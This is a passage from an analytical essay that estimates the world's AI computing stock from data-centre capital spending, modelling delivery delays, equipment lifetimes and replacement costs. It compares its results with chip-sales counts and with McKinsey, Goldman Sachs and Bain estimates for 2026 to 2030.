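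Epoch AI was unsure how much lead times would lengthen. At the end of its essay, it mentions eight months per tenfold increase and calls four plausible. An estimate for the next two or three years can reasonably keep lead times constant. For a longer forecast, adding four to twelve months per tenfold increase covers Epoch AI's range.

### Delivery shares

To include the delay in the estimate, an analyst can divide each year's spending among the years in which its compute enters service:

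compute added in year t = w₀ × B(t) ÷ c(t) + w₁ × B(t−1) ÷ c(t−1) + w₂ × B(t−2) ÷ c(t−2)

B is the AI budget and c is the unit cost in the year of the spending. The delivery shares w₀, w₁ and w₂ are the fractions of the purchased compute that enter service in the same year, the next year and the year after that. They add up to 1.

Amazon's description of its spending suggests rough values. If a company buys servers evenly through the year and each waits three months to start work, 75% start in the same year and 25% in the next. If it spreads payment for each building evenly over the two years before the site opens, 25% of a year's building money goes to sites that open that year, 50% to sites that open the next year and 25% to sites that open the year after. With two thirds of the budget going to servers and one third to buildings, the combined shares are 58%, 33% and 8%, or about 60/30/10.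 If servers wait six months instead of three, the shares are about 40/50/10.

The formula treats money spent on buildings as if it bought compute directly, which works only while companies buy buildings and servers in their usual proportions. When a company reports its server spending, it is more accurate to divide that spending by the unit cost of servers and use the 75/25 split.

The delay matters more when the budget grows quickly, because last year's spending is much smaller than this year's. The table shows the cost of the compute that enters service in a year as a percentage of the money spent that year.

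| Yearly growth in the budget | Shares of 60/30/10 | Shares of 40/50/10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 92% | 89% |
| 50% | 84% | 78% |
| 100% | 78% | 68% |

Suppose an AI budget grows from $400 billion to $600 billion and then $900 billion, and that 60% of each year's spending enters service that year, 30% the next year and 10% the year after. Equipment and buildings worth $760 billion then enter service in the third year ($540 billion + $180 billion + $40 billion). If the budget stays at $900 billion in the fourth year, the amount entering service rises 14%, to $870 billion. If it falls by a third, to $600 billion, the amount entering service falls only 9%, to $690 billion. Additions to compute are therefore a poor early sign that investment is slowing.

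Construction delays move more of the spending into later years. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* cites SynMax data in reporting that major projects will miss their deadlines by more than three months. If 40% of a year's new capacity opened exactly three months late, and openings were otherwise spread evenly through the year, 10% of that year's new capacity would open the following year instead.

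Some sources claim much larger delays. Bryant (2026), in *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*, cites a finding by the research firm Currence that half of the large projects announced for 2026 have yet to break ground. SemiAnalysis dismisses similar claims because they are based on announcements taken at face value. The dispute matters less for a capital estimate than it seems, because developers usually spend little of a project's budget before breaking ground.

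### Paid for but not yet running

The value of assets waiting to enter service gives an independent check on the delivery shares. *AI芯片越造越多，数据中心电却不够用* (卜, 2026), a summary of Bryant's column, reports that AI companies hold nearly $350 billion of assets not yet in service. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft were spending at a combined rate of about $840 billion a year in the third quarter, so these assets equal about five months of spending. The 60/30/10 shares imply an average wait of about six months, based on three months for servers and twelve for buildings, weighted by their parts of the budget. The agreement is encouraging but rough, because the $350 billion may cover a different group of companies.

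Chips can wait longer than three months when a site has no power. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) describes internal emails, seen by Business Insider, about Amazon taking ownership of server racks before their data centres are ready. The company expected to receive about $5 billion of Nvidia racks in August and roughly $3 billion a month after that. It is storing some of them in warehouses, and one team complained that it had no clear forecast for installing them. An Amazon spokesperson called the storage "best business practice". Since $3 billion a month is about a sixth of Amazon's average capex, a long wait for these racks would noticeably lower the company's same-year delivery share.

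Zitron goes much further, arguing that Nvidia's growth comes almost entirely from speculative purchases that take years to install. Part of his evidence is Bloomberg's report that only about 2 of Microsoft's 12 gigawatts of capacity are for AI-specific chips. This does not show that chips are idle, because the other 10 gigawatts can run ordinary cloud servers. If most equipment waited for years, idle assets would also be worth more than a year's spending, but they are worth only five months' spending. Still, on Bloomberg's figures, counting all of Microsoft's capacity as AI capacity would overstate its AI capacity about sixfold.

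### How long equipment stays in use

Amazon puts the useful life of chips, servers and network equipment at five to six years, and Alphabet generally depreciates its own over six. These lives determine how quickly the cost reduces reported profit, but the owner can switch a machine off before or after its useful life ends in the accounts.

Current prices and contracts support the longer lives. FactSet found that older Nvidia chips are holding their rental and resale prices, partly because compute is scarce. Amazon's five-year contracts suggest that customers expect the equipment to remain useful. Zitron reports that Microsoft's AI fleet still consists mainly of H100 and H200 chips.

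An owner with spare power has good reason to keep old chips running as long as their income covers electricity, repairs and other running costs, because the chips are already paid for. Electricity is only about 7% of the yearly cost of a gigawatt of capacity in Epoch AI's model, so rental prices could fall a long way before electricity alone made old chips unprofitable.

A chip can have a shorter useful life where power is scarce than where money is, because a newer chip can use the same power to do more computing. If energy efficiency improves 40% a year, chips five years newer provide 5.4 times as much compute from the same power. Bryant reports that BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, suggests removing older chips from existing data centres to make room for Nvidia's latest.

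Failures also shrink the stock, unless owners repair or replace the broken chips. At an assumed failure rate of 5% a year, 86% of the original chips would still work after three years, 77% after five and 70% after seven. In the *GATE* model, the stock loses 30% a year, which leaves 17% after five years, but that rate includes obsolescence as well as wear.

The assumed useful life starts to matter once a boom ends. Suppose additions grow 2.5-fold a year until they reach 10 million H100-equivalents, then stay at that level.

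| Useful life | Stock when growth stops | Stock five years later |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 15.6 million | 30 million |
| 5 years | 16.5 million | 50 million |
| 7 years | 16.6 million | 64 million |

Five years after growth stops, the seven-year life gives more than twice the stock of the three-year life.

A three-year life would also be a financial problem. Jassy told investors that servers and network equipment take a little less than three years, on average, to earn back their cost. Nearly all the profit therefore comes after that.

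### Spending to stand still

Replacing a gigawatt of computing equipment costs less than building a new gigawatt data centre, because the building outlasts the equipment. Amazon expects a data centre to last more than 30 years and hold at least five or six generations of equipment. At Epoch AI's prices, new equipment for a gigawatt of server power costs $30 billion. The building and its utilities, which last about 30 years, cost another $14 billion.

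If equipment lasts five years, keeping one gigawatt in service therefore costs an average of $6.5 billion a year, with $6 billion going to equipment and about $0.5 billion to the building. The table shows how much of a steady $720 billion AI budget, the central estimate for 2026, would go to replacement, depending on the size of the stock.

| Server power in service | 3-year life | 5-year life | 7-year life |
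|---|---|---|---|
| 25 GW | 36% | 22% | 17% |
| 50 GW | 73% | 45% | 33% |
| 100 GW | 145% | 90% | 66% |

Epoch AI estimates that AI compute worldwide draws tens of gigawatts, so the first two rows are the closest to current conditions. But the table assumes an even mix of equipment ages, while most of today's equipment is new. If additions have grown 2.5-fold a year, the five-year-old equipment due for retirement has only 1% as much compute as the year's additions. Operators would have to pay to replace 2026's purchases around 2031.

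A steady budget of $720 billion a year could maintain at most about 69 gigawatts if chips last three years, 111 if they last five and 151 if they last seven. Compute could keep growing after power capacity levelled off, because each replacement would use better chips. If compute per dollar improved 20% a year, replacing the compute of a five-year-old chip would cost 40% of the original price. If it improved 40% a year, the replacement would cost 19% of the original price.

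## A worked estimate for 2026 to 2028

The central budgets would roughly double the world's AI compute in both 2026 and 2027. The stock would rise from about 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to 33 million at the end of 2026 and 66 million at the end of 2027. With slower budget growth in 2028, it would reach 115 million by the end of that year. Based on counts of chips sold, the figure for 2026 seems about a fifth too low. Both these estimates and the chip counts measure H100-equivalents by 8-bit operations.

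### Dividing the budget by the unit cost

The simplest version takes TrendForce's capex forecasts for nine large cloud companies, assumes that 75% goes to AI, and divides by the cost of a gigawatt:

2026: $957 billion × 0.75 ÷ $44 billion = 16.3 gigawatts

2027: $1.5 trillion × 0.75 ÷ $47 billion = 23.9 gigawatts

The 2027 result has a unit problem, because Foxconn's $47 billion figure for Vera Rubin is probably per gigawatt of site power. For a hyperscaler's site, that is about $64 billion per gigawatt of server power. But many of the chips bought in 2027 will be cheaper types. If Vera Rubin accounts for half the gigawatts and the rest still cost $44 billion each, the average is $54 billion per gigawatt of server power.

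The AI budgets in this calculation, $718 billion and $1,125 billion, are within 3% of the central budgets of $720 billion and $1,150 billion, which also include spending by investors outside the nine companies. At the corrected cost, the central budgets pay for 16.4 gigawatts in 2026 and 21.3 in 2027.

A forecast from outside TrendForce supports the 2026 budget. In July, IDC (2026) predicted $497 billion of spending on AI infrastructure for the year. If this covers only computing equipment, which makes up about two thirds of AI capex, the full budget would be about $745 billion, 4% above the central figure.

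### Delivery delays

With delivery shares of 60% in the year of spending, 30% in the next and 10% in the year after, the 2026 figure also depends on the 2024 and 2025 budgets. TrendForce's growth rate of 106% implies that the nine companies' 2025 capex was $465 billion, which at a 75% share gives an AI budget of about $350 billion. Assuming the AI budget grew 70% in 2025, it was about $205 billion in 2024. At $44 billion per gigawatt, the 2025 budget bought 8.0 gigawatts and the 2024 budget bought 4.7.

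| Year of spending | Gigawatts bought | Enter service in 2026 | Enter service in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4.7 | 0.5 | – |
| 2025 | 8.0 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 2026 | 16.4 | 9.8 | 4.9 |
| 2027 | 21.3 | – | 12.8 |
| Total | | 12.7 | 18.5 |

The delay lowers the 2026 figure by 23% and the 2027 figure by 13%. It matters less in 2027 because the budget grows more slowly that year.

### The existing stock and retirements

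To get the total computing power from these additions, we need to know how much was already running. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in operation then, assuming that chips take one quarter to enter service.

The power these chips need is less certain. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, the 15 million H100-equivalents in an earlier count needed over 10 gigawatts. The power figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* cover only the chips, at their rated maximum draw. Servers need 1.53 times as much, or a little over 15 gigawatts. At about one gigawatt per million H100-equivalents, the 16 million in operation needed about 16 gigawatts of server power.

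With a useful life of five years, owners retire only chips from 2022 or earlier by the end of 2027. There are few of these. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Dividing 20 million by 3.3 three times leaves about 0.6 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2022. Even if these old chips supply only about half as much compute per gigawatt as the average, they use only about one gigawatt. Splitting their retirement evenly between the two years gives:

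End of 2026: 16 + 12.7 − 0.5 = 28.2 gigawatts

End of 2027: 28.2 + 18.5 − 0.5 = 46.2 gigawatts

### Converting to H100-equivalents

Recent equipment supplies about 1.4 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt of server power. In late November 2026, Epoch AI's data on the largest sites listed OpenAI's site in Abilene with 1.02 million H100-equivalents and 824 megawatts of IT power. IT power is 1.14 times server power, so the site has 1.41 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt of server power. A GB200 rack that draws 132 kilowatts gives nearly the same figure, 1.38 million.

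Sites with other chips can differ a lot. Amazon's New Carlisle site, built for Anthropic with Amazon's own Trainium chips, has about 0.9 million per gigawatt of server power. The five largest sites together average 1.25 million. The calculation uses 1.4 million for 2026 because the cost per gigawatt is also based mainly on Nvidia systems. A gigawatt of Trainium chips supplies less compute but also costs less.

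If energy efficiency keeps improving at its historical rate of 40% a year, each gigawatt will support about 2 million H100-equivalents in 2027. Companies usually buy servers only a few months before using them, so we can assume that most of the capacity that opens in a year holds that year's chips. Additions are then 17.7 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 37.0 million in 2027. With 0.3 million retired each year, the stock reaches 33.4 million in 2026 and 70.1 million in 2027.

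In 2027, the stock rises 64% in gigawatts and 110% in H100-equivalents.

### Adding the price increase

The costs so far mostly use 2025 prices, which predate most of the rise in memory prices. Nvidia's own price adjustments take effect in early 2027, so it is reasonable to assume that the full unit cost rises 5% in 2026 and another 10% in 2027, on top of the higher cost of moving to Vera Rubin. This raises the unit cost to about $46 billion per gigawatt in 2026 and $62 billion in 2027. The 2027 figure may be slightly too high, because Foxconn's estimate may already include some of the increase.

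TrendForce's server forecast provides a rough check on the 35% rise in cost per gigawatt used here. According to EconoTimes, TrendForce expects shipments to grow almost 36% in 2027 and revenue to grow about 92%, so revenue per server would rise about 41%. Both the 35% and the 41% combine higher prices with better equipment.

Another TrendForce forecast, *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026), points to much larger price increases. It projects that the two main types of memory chip will take 47% of cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68% in 2027. With total capex growing 50%, spending on everything else would fall by 9%. That is hard to reconcile with 36% more AI servers, so these percentages are better treated as a warning about prices than as inputs to the calculation.

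The table shows how each step changes the result.

| Step | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple division | 16.3 GW bought | 23.9 GW bought |
| Central budgets, all costs per gigawatt of server power | 16.4 GW bought | 21.3 GW bought |
| Delivery delays | 12.7 GW enter service | 18.5 GW enter service |
| Existing stock and retirements | 28.2 GW at year's end | 46.2 GW at year's end |
| Conversion to compute | 33.4 million H100-equivalents | 70.1 million H100-equivalents |
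| Price increase | 32.8 million (27.7 GW) | 65.8 million (43.9 GW) |

The price increase removes 6% of the stock at the end of 2027, but it removes 10% of the compute added that year.

These are world totals. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If the stock at the end of 2026 is divided the same way, the United States would have about 24 million H100-equivalents and China about 3 million.

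### Low, central and high budgets for 2028

The three cases for 2028 depend mainly on how much outside money companies can raise. In the low case they can raise none, and AI spending falls 3%. In the central case spending grows 23%, in line with operating cash flow. In the high case outside money funds a rising share of spending, which grows 50%. Each case starts from the 2027 budget in the same case.

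All three cases assume that each gigawatt bought in 2028 costs about $74 billion, the same as one with Vera Rubin after the price increases, and supplies 2.7 million H100-equivalents. They also assume that owners retire the chips sold in 2023, about 1.3 million H100-equivalents.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI budget, 2026 | $625bn | $720bn | $815bn |
| AI budget, 2027 | $945bn | $1,150bn | $1,375bn |
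| AI budget, 2028 | $917bn | $1,415bn | $2,063bn |
| Stock at end of 2026 (H100-equivalents) | 31 million | 33 million | 35 million |
| Stock at end of 2027 | 59 million | 66 million | 73 million |
| Stock at end of 2028 | 94 million | 115 million | 140 million |
| Server power at end of 2028 | 52 GW | 61 GW | 72 GW |

The high budget for 2028 is 2.25 times the low one, but the stock running at the end of that year is only 1.5 times as large. This is because companies will have bought much of that equipment before 2028, and 40% of what they buy during the year will not yet be in service.

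The high case probably overstates the compute, because it uses the same prices as the other two cases, and a large budget may be partly a result of high prices.

Budget forecasts have risen quickly. In May, TrendForce (2026) expected the nine companies to spend about $830 billion in 2026, and by October its forecast was 15% higher. Its forecast for 2027 rose from about $1.3 trillion in August (Evertiq, *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026*, 2026) to over $1.5 trillion in October. Raising the central budget by 15% in 2028 alone would increase the year-end stock by only 4%.

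Some forecasts for 2028 are much higher. Stock Alarm's *What Is One Megawatt of AI Worth?* cites an August interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel for a forecast of more than $2 trillion in spending on IT equipment, or $3–4 trillion including data centres and energy. Part of that money would pay for power plants and buildings that open later, so dividing the full amount by the unit cost would overstate the compute added in 2028.

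### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input of the central case at a time, from 2026 onwards. It gives the stock in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Input | Change | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central case | None | 66 | 115 |
| AI share of capex | 10 percentage points lower | 60 | 103 |
| | 10 percentage points higher | 72 | 127 |
| Unit cost | 25% lower | 81 | 146 |
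| | 25% higher | 57 | 96 |
| Delivery shares (60/30/10) | 75/25/0 | 70 | 120 |
| | 40/50/10 | 62 | 111 |
| Useful life (5 years) | 3 years | 60 | 101 |
| | 7 years | 66 | 116 |

The unit cost matters most because it affects everything companies buy in all three years and its plausible range is wide. S&P Global's lowest estimate, converted to server power, is 23% below the $44 billion used here. A Vera Rubin site with more overhead would cost 17% more per gigawatt of server power than the hyperscaler's site assumed here, even before any further rise in memory prices.

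The AI share matters less than the unit cost because it is less uncertain. Raising the share by a tenth of its value has nearly the same effect as cutting the unit cost by a tenth, but a change of ten percentage points in the share, up or down, changes the AI budget by only about 13%.

The delay affects a single year's additions more than the stock. In 2026, additions range from 15.0 million H100-equivalents with the slower delivery shares to 19.2 million with the faster ones, but most of the delayed equipment is running by the end of 2028. Useful life affects the stock more. A three-year life barely affects 2026, but by the end of 2028 it removes everything in service at the end of 2025.

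### Comparing the result with chip sales

Epoch AI estimates chip sales mainly from chip designers' revenue and prices, so its counts are a largely independent check on an estimate based on cloud companies' capex.

Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives Nvidia's shipments in the last quarter of 2025 as 2.96 million H100-equivalents, 65.5% of the total for the designers it covers, so the total is about 4.5 million. At the 2.5-fold yearly growth that Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, sales over the four quarters of 2026 would add up to about 33 million H100-equivalents.

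Google's chips fit this trend. Google accounted for 0.98 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. Three quarters later, Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPUs, according to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. That is growth of about 2.6-fold a year.

Compute in service can be estimated in a similar way. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* puts the world total at 20.2 million H100-equivalents on 31 March 2026. Chips sold in the first three quarters of 2026 should all be running by the end of the year if they take one quarter to enter service. On the 2.5-fold trend, they would add about 22 million, for a total of about 42 million.

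Epoch AI also tracks 99 data centres with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. It estimates that they contained 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December, with a 90% confidence interval of 30–79%. If they also have 46% of AI data centres' IT power, the world total is 34 gigawatts of IT power, or 30 gigawatts of server power. At the average compute per gigawatt of the five largest sites, that gives about 37 million H100-equivalents.

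| | Estimate from capital | Estimate from Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Compute bought or sold in 2026 | 22 million | 33 million |
| Compute in service, end of 2026 | 33 million | 42 million |
| Server power in service | 28 GW at year's end | 30 GW in early December |

The figures based on Epoch AI's data are not independent, because Epoch AI uses its chip sales database to calculate the 46%. The power figure is especially uncertain, and the confidence interval alone gives a range of 17 to 46 gigawatts.

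The capital estimate is about a fifth below the chip count for the end of 2026. Both start with 16 million H100-equivalents, so the shortfall in the year's additions is larger. The capital estimate adds 17 million, while the chip count adds 26 million. Three differences explain most of this gap:

1. **The delay is probably too long.** The 60/30/10 shares apply the same delay to servers and buildings combined, whereas chips need only about a quarter to enter service. Counting just the money for servers, with 75% starting in the same year, raises the additions to 18.8 million.
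2. **The AI budget may be too small.** Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October was $115.8 billion, or $463 billion at a yearly rate. That is nearly all of TrendForce's forecast for AI server revenue in 2026, although Nvidia supplies only about two thirds of the compute. Nvidia's revenue was lower earlier in the year and includes other products, but a budget closer to the high case of $815 billion is plausible. It would raise the additions to 20.9 million.
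3. **Custom chips cost less.** Google pays about $4,400 per H100-equivalent for its TPU v6e, at the late-2025 prices in Epoch AI's data, compared with $14,800 for Nvidia's GB200. If all other costs are the same, a full installation costs about 36% less per unit of compute. With TPUs supplying a fifth of new compute, the same money buys about 8% more, which raises the additions to 22.6 million.

The remaining gap is about 13% of the chip count, well within its margin of error. Most of Epoch AI's sales estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5, and the chip count for 2026 is partly an extrapolation.

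A forecast for later years should start from the chip count of 42 million at the end of 2026 rather than the calculated stock of 33 million. With the central additions unchanged, the stock would be about 75 million at the end of 2027 and 124 million at the end of 2028. If the additions in 2027 are also a third too low, the stock at the end of that year would be about 92 million. That is still below the 107 million that would be in service if chip sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year.

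### Common mistakes

Four mistakes can change the result by more than most of the refinements above:

- **Mixing server power with whole-site power.** Dividing the 2026 budget of $720 billion by $30 billion, Epoch AI's cost per gigawatt of site power, gives 24 gigawatts of site power, not the 16.4 gigawatts of server power that the money buys.
- **Treating all capex as AI.** Dividing the full $957 billion by $44 billion gives 21.8 gigawatts for 2026 instead of 16.3. The error is a third of the correct answer, and it can pass unnoticed because the total looks plausible beside estimates of site power.
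- **Counting leased capacity twice.** If a neocloud buys $50 billion of servers and a hyperscaler records them as a finance lease, adding both companies' capex creates about 1.1 gigawatts that do not exist. The same mistake can affect stocks. According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly use compute rented from cloud companies, so adding their compute to the cloud companies' own counts most of it twice.
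- **Ignoring delay.** If everything bought in 2026 started work that year, additions would be 21.9 million H100-equivalents instead of 17.1 million, an overestimate of 28%.

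## Estimating the capital a scenario requires

Published estimates of the capital AI data centres need by about 2030 range from under $3 trillion to $11 trillion. Much of the spread arises because the estimates cover different years and assets. Most estimates that cover only AI and state a capacity imply a cost of $39–47 billion per added gigawatt.

### From a path for compute to yearly spending

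An analyst starts by choosing how much capacity should be running at the end of each year. The capacity that has to open in a year is the growth in that stock plus whatever retires. Replacements need only new equipment, so the two have different costs:

cost of a year's openings = growth × full unit cost + retirements × equipment cost

Companies pay part of this cost in earlier years. The delivery shares of 60/30/10 work in reverse here. If K(t) is the cost of everything that opens in year t, then:

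spending in year t = 0.6 × K(t) + 0.3 × K(t+1) + 0.1 × K(t+2)

Suppose AI servers draw 30 gigawatts at the end of 2026, and a forecaster expects this to grow by 20 gigawatts a year, reaching 110 gigawatts four years later. New capacity costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, and replacement equipment costs $30 billion per gigawatt. Suppose also that servers have a useful life of five years and that owners retire 1, 2, 4 and 8 gigawatts in successive years.

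| | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in stock | 20 GW | 20 GW | 20 GW | 20 GW | 80 GW |
| Retirements replaced | 1 GW | 2 GW | 4 GW | 8 GW | 15 GW |
| Cost of the year's openings | $910bn | $940bn | $1,000bn | $1,120bn | $3,970bn |
| Spending if growth continues after 2030 | $928bn | $976bn | $1,069bn | $1,222bn | $4,195bn |
| Spending if investment stops after 2030 | $928bn | $976bn | $936bn | $672bn | $3,512bn |

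Multiplying 80 gigawatts by $44 billion per gigawatt would give $3.5 trillion, which leaves out the $450 billion of replacements. The scenarios in the last two rows both have 110 gigawatts in 2030, but their required capex differs by almost $700 billion because one includes early spending on sites that open in 2031 and 2032. An estimate of required capex therefore needs an assumption about the years after the scenario ends.

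The capital required also depends on the unit used to set the target. This scenario replaces old equipment gigawatt for gigawatt. A target in H100-equivalents would need fewer replacements, because newer chips are more efficient.

### McKinsey's three scenarios

In April 2025, the consulting firm McKinsey published *The cost of compute*, a widely quoted article that puts the AI investment needed by 2030 at $5.2 trillion in its baseline scenario. The "$7 trillion" in its subtitle is rounded up from $6.7 trillion, a total that includes $1.5 trillion for data centres that run non-AI computing. Dividing that total by AI capacity alone would overstate the cost per unit of capacity by more than a quarter.

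A 2025 chart from the Japanese bank MUFG, *AI Capex Demands Larger than Most Global Economies*, reproduces McKinsey's breakdown of each scenario. Dividing each part by the capacity added gives the following costs per unit of capacity.

| | Constrained | Baseline | Accelerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI capacity added, 2025–2030 | 78 GW | 125 GW | 205 GW |
| Capital | $3.7tn | $5.2tn | $7.9tn |
| Capital per added gigawatt | $47bn | $42bn | $39bn |
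| – IT equipment | $33bn | $26bn | $23bn |
| – Buildings and their equipment | $13bn | $13bn | $13bn |
| – Power plants and transmission | $3bn | $2bn | $3bn |

The parts of the constrained scenario add up to slightly more than its total because the published figures are rounded.

The cost per gigawatt falls as the build-out gets larger, and the fall is entirely in IT equipment. Replacement is a likelier explanation than bulk discounts. According to the notes that MUFG reproduces, the IT figure includes replacing accelerators every four years. Some of those accelerators were already running before the period began, and replacing them costs the same whether the world then adds 78 gigawatts or 205, so a larger build-out spreads that cost over more gigawatts.

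IT spending in all three scenarios fits a fixed $1.3 trillion plus $16.5 billion for each gigawatt added. The fixed amount is close to the estimated cost of replacing equipment as it ages. McKinsey's *Data center demands* gives 44 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2025, 13 of them added that year, which leaves 31 gigawatts from before. Replacing those 31 gigawatts every four years, along with the capacity added in 2025 and 2026, would take about 75 gigawatts of equipment by 2030. At $16.5 billion per gigawatt, that comes to $1.2 trillion.

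McKinsey's baseline of $42 billion per gigawatt is close to Epoch AI's $44 billion only by coincidence. The accelerated scenario has 127 more gigawatts than the constrained one and costs $4.2 trillion more, or about $33 billion per additional gigawatt. Half of that is for IT equipment, well below the $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power in Epoch AI's database. McKinsey probably counts IT power as well, since its building costs nearly match Epoch AI's on that basis. At Epoch AI's price for IT equipment, the baseline would rise from $5.2 trillion to about $7.1 trillion and the accelerated scenario from $7.9 trillion to about $10.6 trillion.

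McKinsey also divides the $5.2 trillion by who receives it. About 60% goes to makers of chips and computing hardware, 15% to builders and 25% to "energizers". Most of the energizers' $1.3 trillion pays for cooling and electrical equipment inside data centres, and only about $0.3 trillion pays for power plants and transmission lines.

### Goldman Sachs's estimate and its four assumptions

*Tracking Trillions* (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026) sets out Goldman Sachs's estimate that capital spending on AI will total $7.6 trillion from 2026 to 2031, with yearly spending rising from $765 billion to $1.6 trillion. Of the total, $5.1 trillion goes to computing equipment, $2.1 trillion to data centres and $0.4 trillion to power.

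Their notes list enough inputs to rebuild the unit cost:

1. Each chip, an Nvidia VR200 from the Vera Rubin generation, costs $80,500 with its share of the server and draws 3 kilowatts. Computing equipment therefore costs $26.8 billion per gigawatt.
2. A new data centre costs $15 million per megawatt, or $15 billion per gigawatt.
3. New power supply costs $2,500 per kilowatt, or $2.5 billion per gigawatt.

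The total is $44.3 billion per gigawatt, almost the same as Epoch AI's figure for server power. According to the notes, each site draws 1.2 times the power of its IT equipment, which would raise the total to $47.8 billion. The published yearly figures fit only if the calculation leaves this overhead out. In 2026, $494 billion of computing equipment amounts to 18.4 gigawatts, and 85% of it needs new buildings. At $15 billion per gigawatt, those buildings would cost $235 billion without the overhead and $282 billion with it. The published figure is $232 billion. Including the overhead in every year would add about $0.5 trillion to the six-year total.

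At $26.8 billion per gigawatt, $5.1 trillion buys 190 gigawatts of equipment. The average cost is $40 billion per gigawatt, below the $44.3 billion for a new site, because some of the equipment goes into existing buildings. That share rises from 15% in 2026 to 30% in 2031.

Lee and Greenbaum identify four assumptions that determine how much capital the build-out needs, and they rank the useful life of AI chips first. Yet in their table for useful lives from three to seven years, only depreciation changes, and capex stays at $7.6 trillion. A shorter life reduces the capacity still running at the end of 2031, from all 190 gigawatts if chips last six years to 147 if they last four and 117 if they last three. Keeping all 190 in service with a four-year life would take another $1.2 trillion of equipment at the same prices.

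The second assumption is the cost of a data centre, which has risen from roughly $10 million per megawatt for ordinary cloud sites to $15–20 million for the newest AI sites. Increasing the assumed cost from $11 million to $19 million per megawatt raises the six-year total from $7.0 trillion to $8.2 trillion.

The mix of chips comes third. Custom chips cost less than Nvidia's, but whether they reduce spending depends on what buyers do with the savings. Lee and Greenbaum assume that buyers mostly purchase more compute, which leaves the total about the same. In their model, Nvidia receives three quarters of the computing budget. If buyers needed a fixed amount of compute instead, moving half of Nvidia's share to chips 40% cheaper would cut the total by about $0.5 trillion. This rough calculation assumes that chips make up about 70% of the cost of computing equipment.

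Finally, shortages of power, workers and equipment can slow construction. Delay alone moves spending to later years and leaves the total roughly unchanged. But if so many projects stalled at once that investors began to doubt revenue would arrive in time, total spending could fall.

These four do not include memory prices. Lee and Greenbaum expect even large swings in those prices to have only a modest effect on the total, because new factories should eventually bring them down. Since they published that view in April, TrendForce has raised its capex forecasts, partly because components have become more expensive. Over one or two years, memory prices deserve more weight than they have in this model.

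### The problem of circular estimates

The Goldman Sachs model begins with Wall Street's forecasts of Nvidia's data centre revenue. It assumes Nvidia receives 75% of all spending on AI computing equipment, divides the forecasts by that share to get total equipment spending, and then adds the cost of the buildings and power the chips would need.

Required capex calculated from forecasts of Nvidia's revenue can't be used to test whether the money exists. Nvidia's revenue is its customers' spending, and analysts who forecast it study the capex plans of Amazon, Microsoft and the other large buyers, so the forecasts already include a judgement about how much those buyers can and will spend. If lenders withdrew, analysts would cut their Nvidia forecasts, required capex would fall along with the available budget, and the coverage ratio would stay near 1.

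The Goldman Sachs model's response to prices shows the problem most clearly. The model keeps spending on computing equipment at $5.1 trillion whatever a chip costs, so more expensive chips mean fewer chips and fewer buildings to house them. The Vera Rubin racks in Foxconn's cost estimate work out at about $126,000 per chip instead of $80,500. At that higher price, the model's total falls from $7.6 trillion to $6.7 trillion and the capacity from 190 gigawatts to 121. If the model started from a need for 190 gigawatts, the same price increase would raise required capex to $10.5 trillion.

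The estimated requirement also rises and falls with Nvidia's sales, even if the need for compute stays the same. Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue equals $463 billion at a yearly rate. The same formula converts this to about $950 billion of AI capex a year, 25% above the model's figure for 2026, although some of the revenue comes from other products.

Lee and Greenbaum describe their model as a framework for testing assumptions and "not a forecast of future spending". It is useful for checking whether planned data centres and power supplies match expected chip sales. If Nvidia's forecasts imply 18 gigawatts of new equipment in a year and companies have budgeted for buildings that hold 12, either the forecasts are too high or some chips will sit unused in warehouses.

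Estimates that start from demand for compute avoid most of this circularity. McKinsey forecasts the capacity that AI will need, 156 gigawatts by 2030 in the baseline, and then estimates what it will cost, so the capital estimate rises if chips become more expensive. Some circularity remains because the sources for McKinsey's demand model include Nvidia's reports to investors, and McKinsey's constrained scenario already assumes supply problems. Demand also depends on price, so customers might not want 156 gigawatts if compute cost 40% more than McKinsey assumed.

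### Lower, higher and longer estimates

The consulting firm Bain (2025) projects that computing will need 200 gigawatts by 2030, half of it in the United States, at a cost of about $500 billion a year. Its article calls the 200 gigawatts the total requirement, while its press release calls it incremental. If companies spend $500 billion a year for five years to add all 200 gigawatts, the cost is $12.5 billion per gigawatt, less than McKinsey's or Goldman Sachs's price for the building alone. Even if 44 of the 200 gigawatts already existed, the cost would be $16 billion per gigawatt. The $500 billion a year is far too low to pay for both the sites and the servers.

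Bain estimates from cloud companies' past ratios of capex to revenue that sustaining $500 billion of yearly capex takes $2 trillion of yearly revenue, or four dollars of revenue for each dollar invested. It finds that even if companies moved all their on-premises computing to the cloud and reinvested the savings they expect from using AI in sales, marketing, customer support and research, the total would be $800 billion short.

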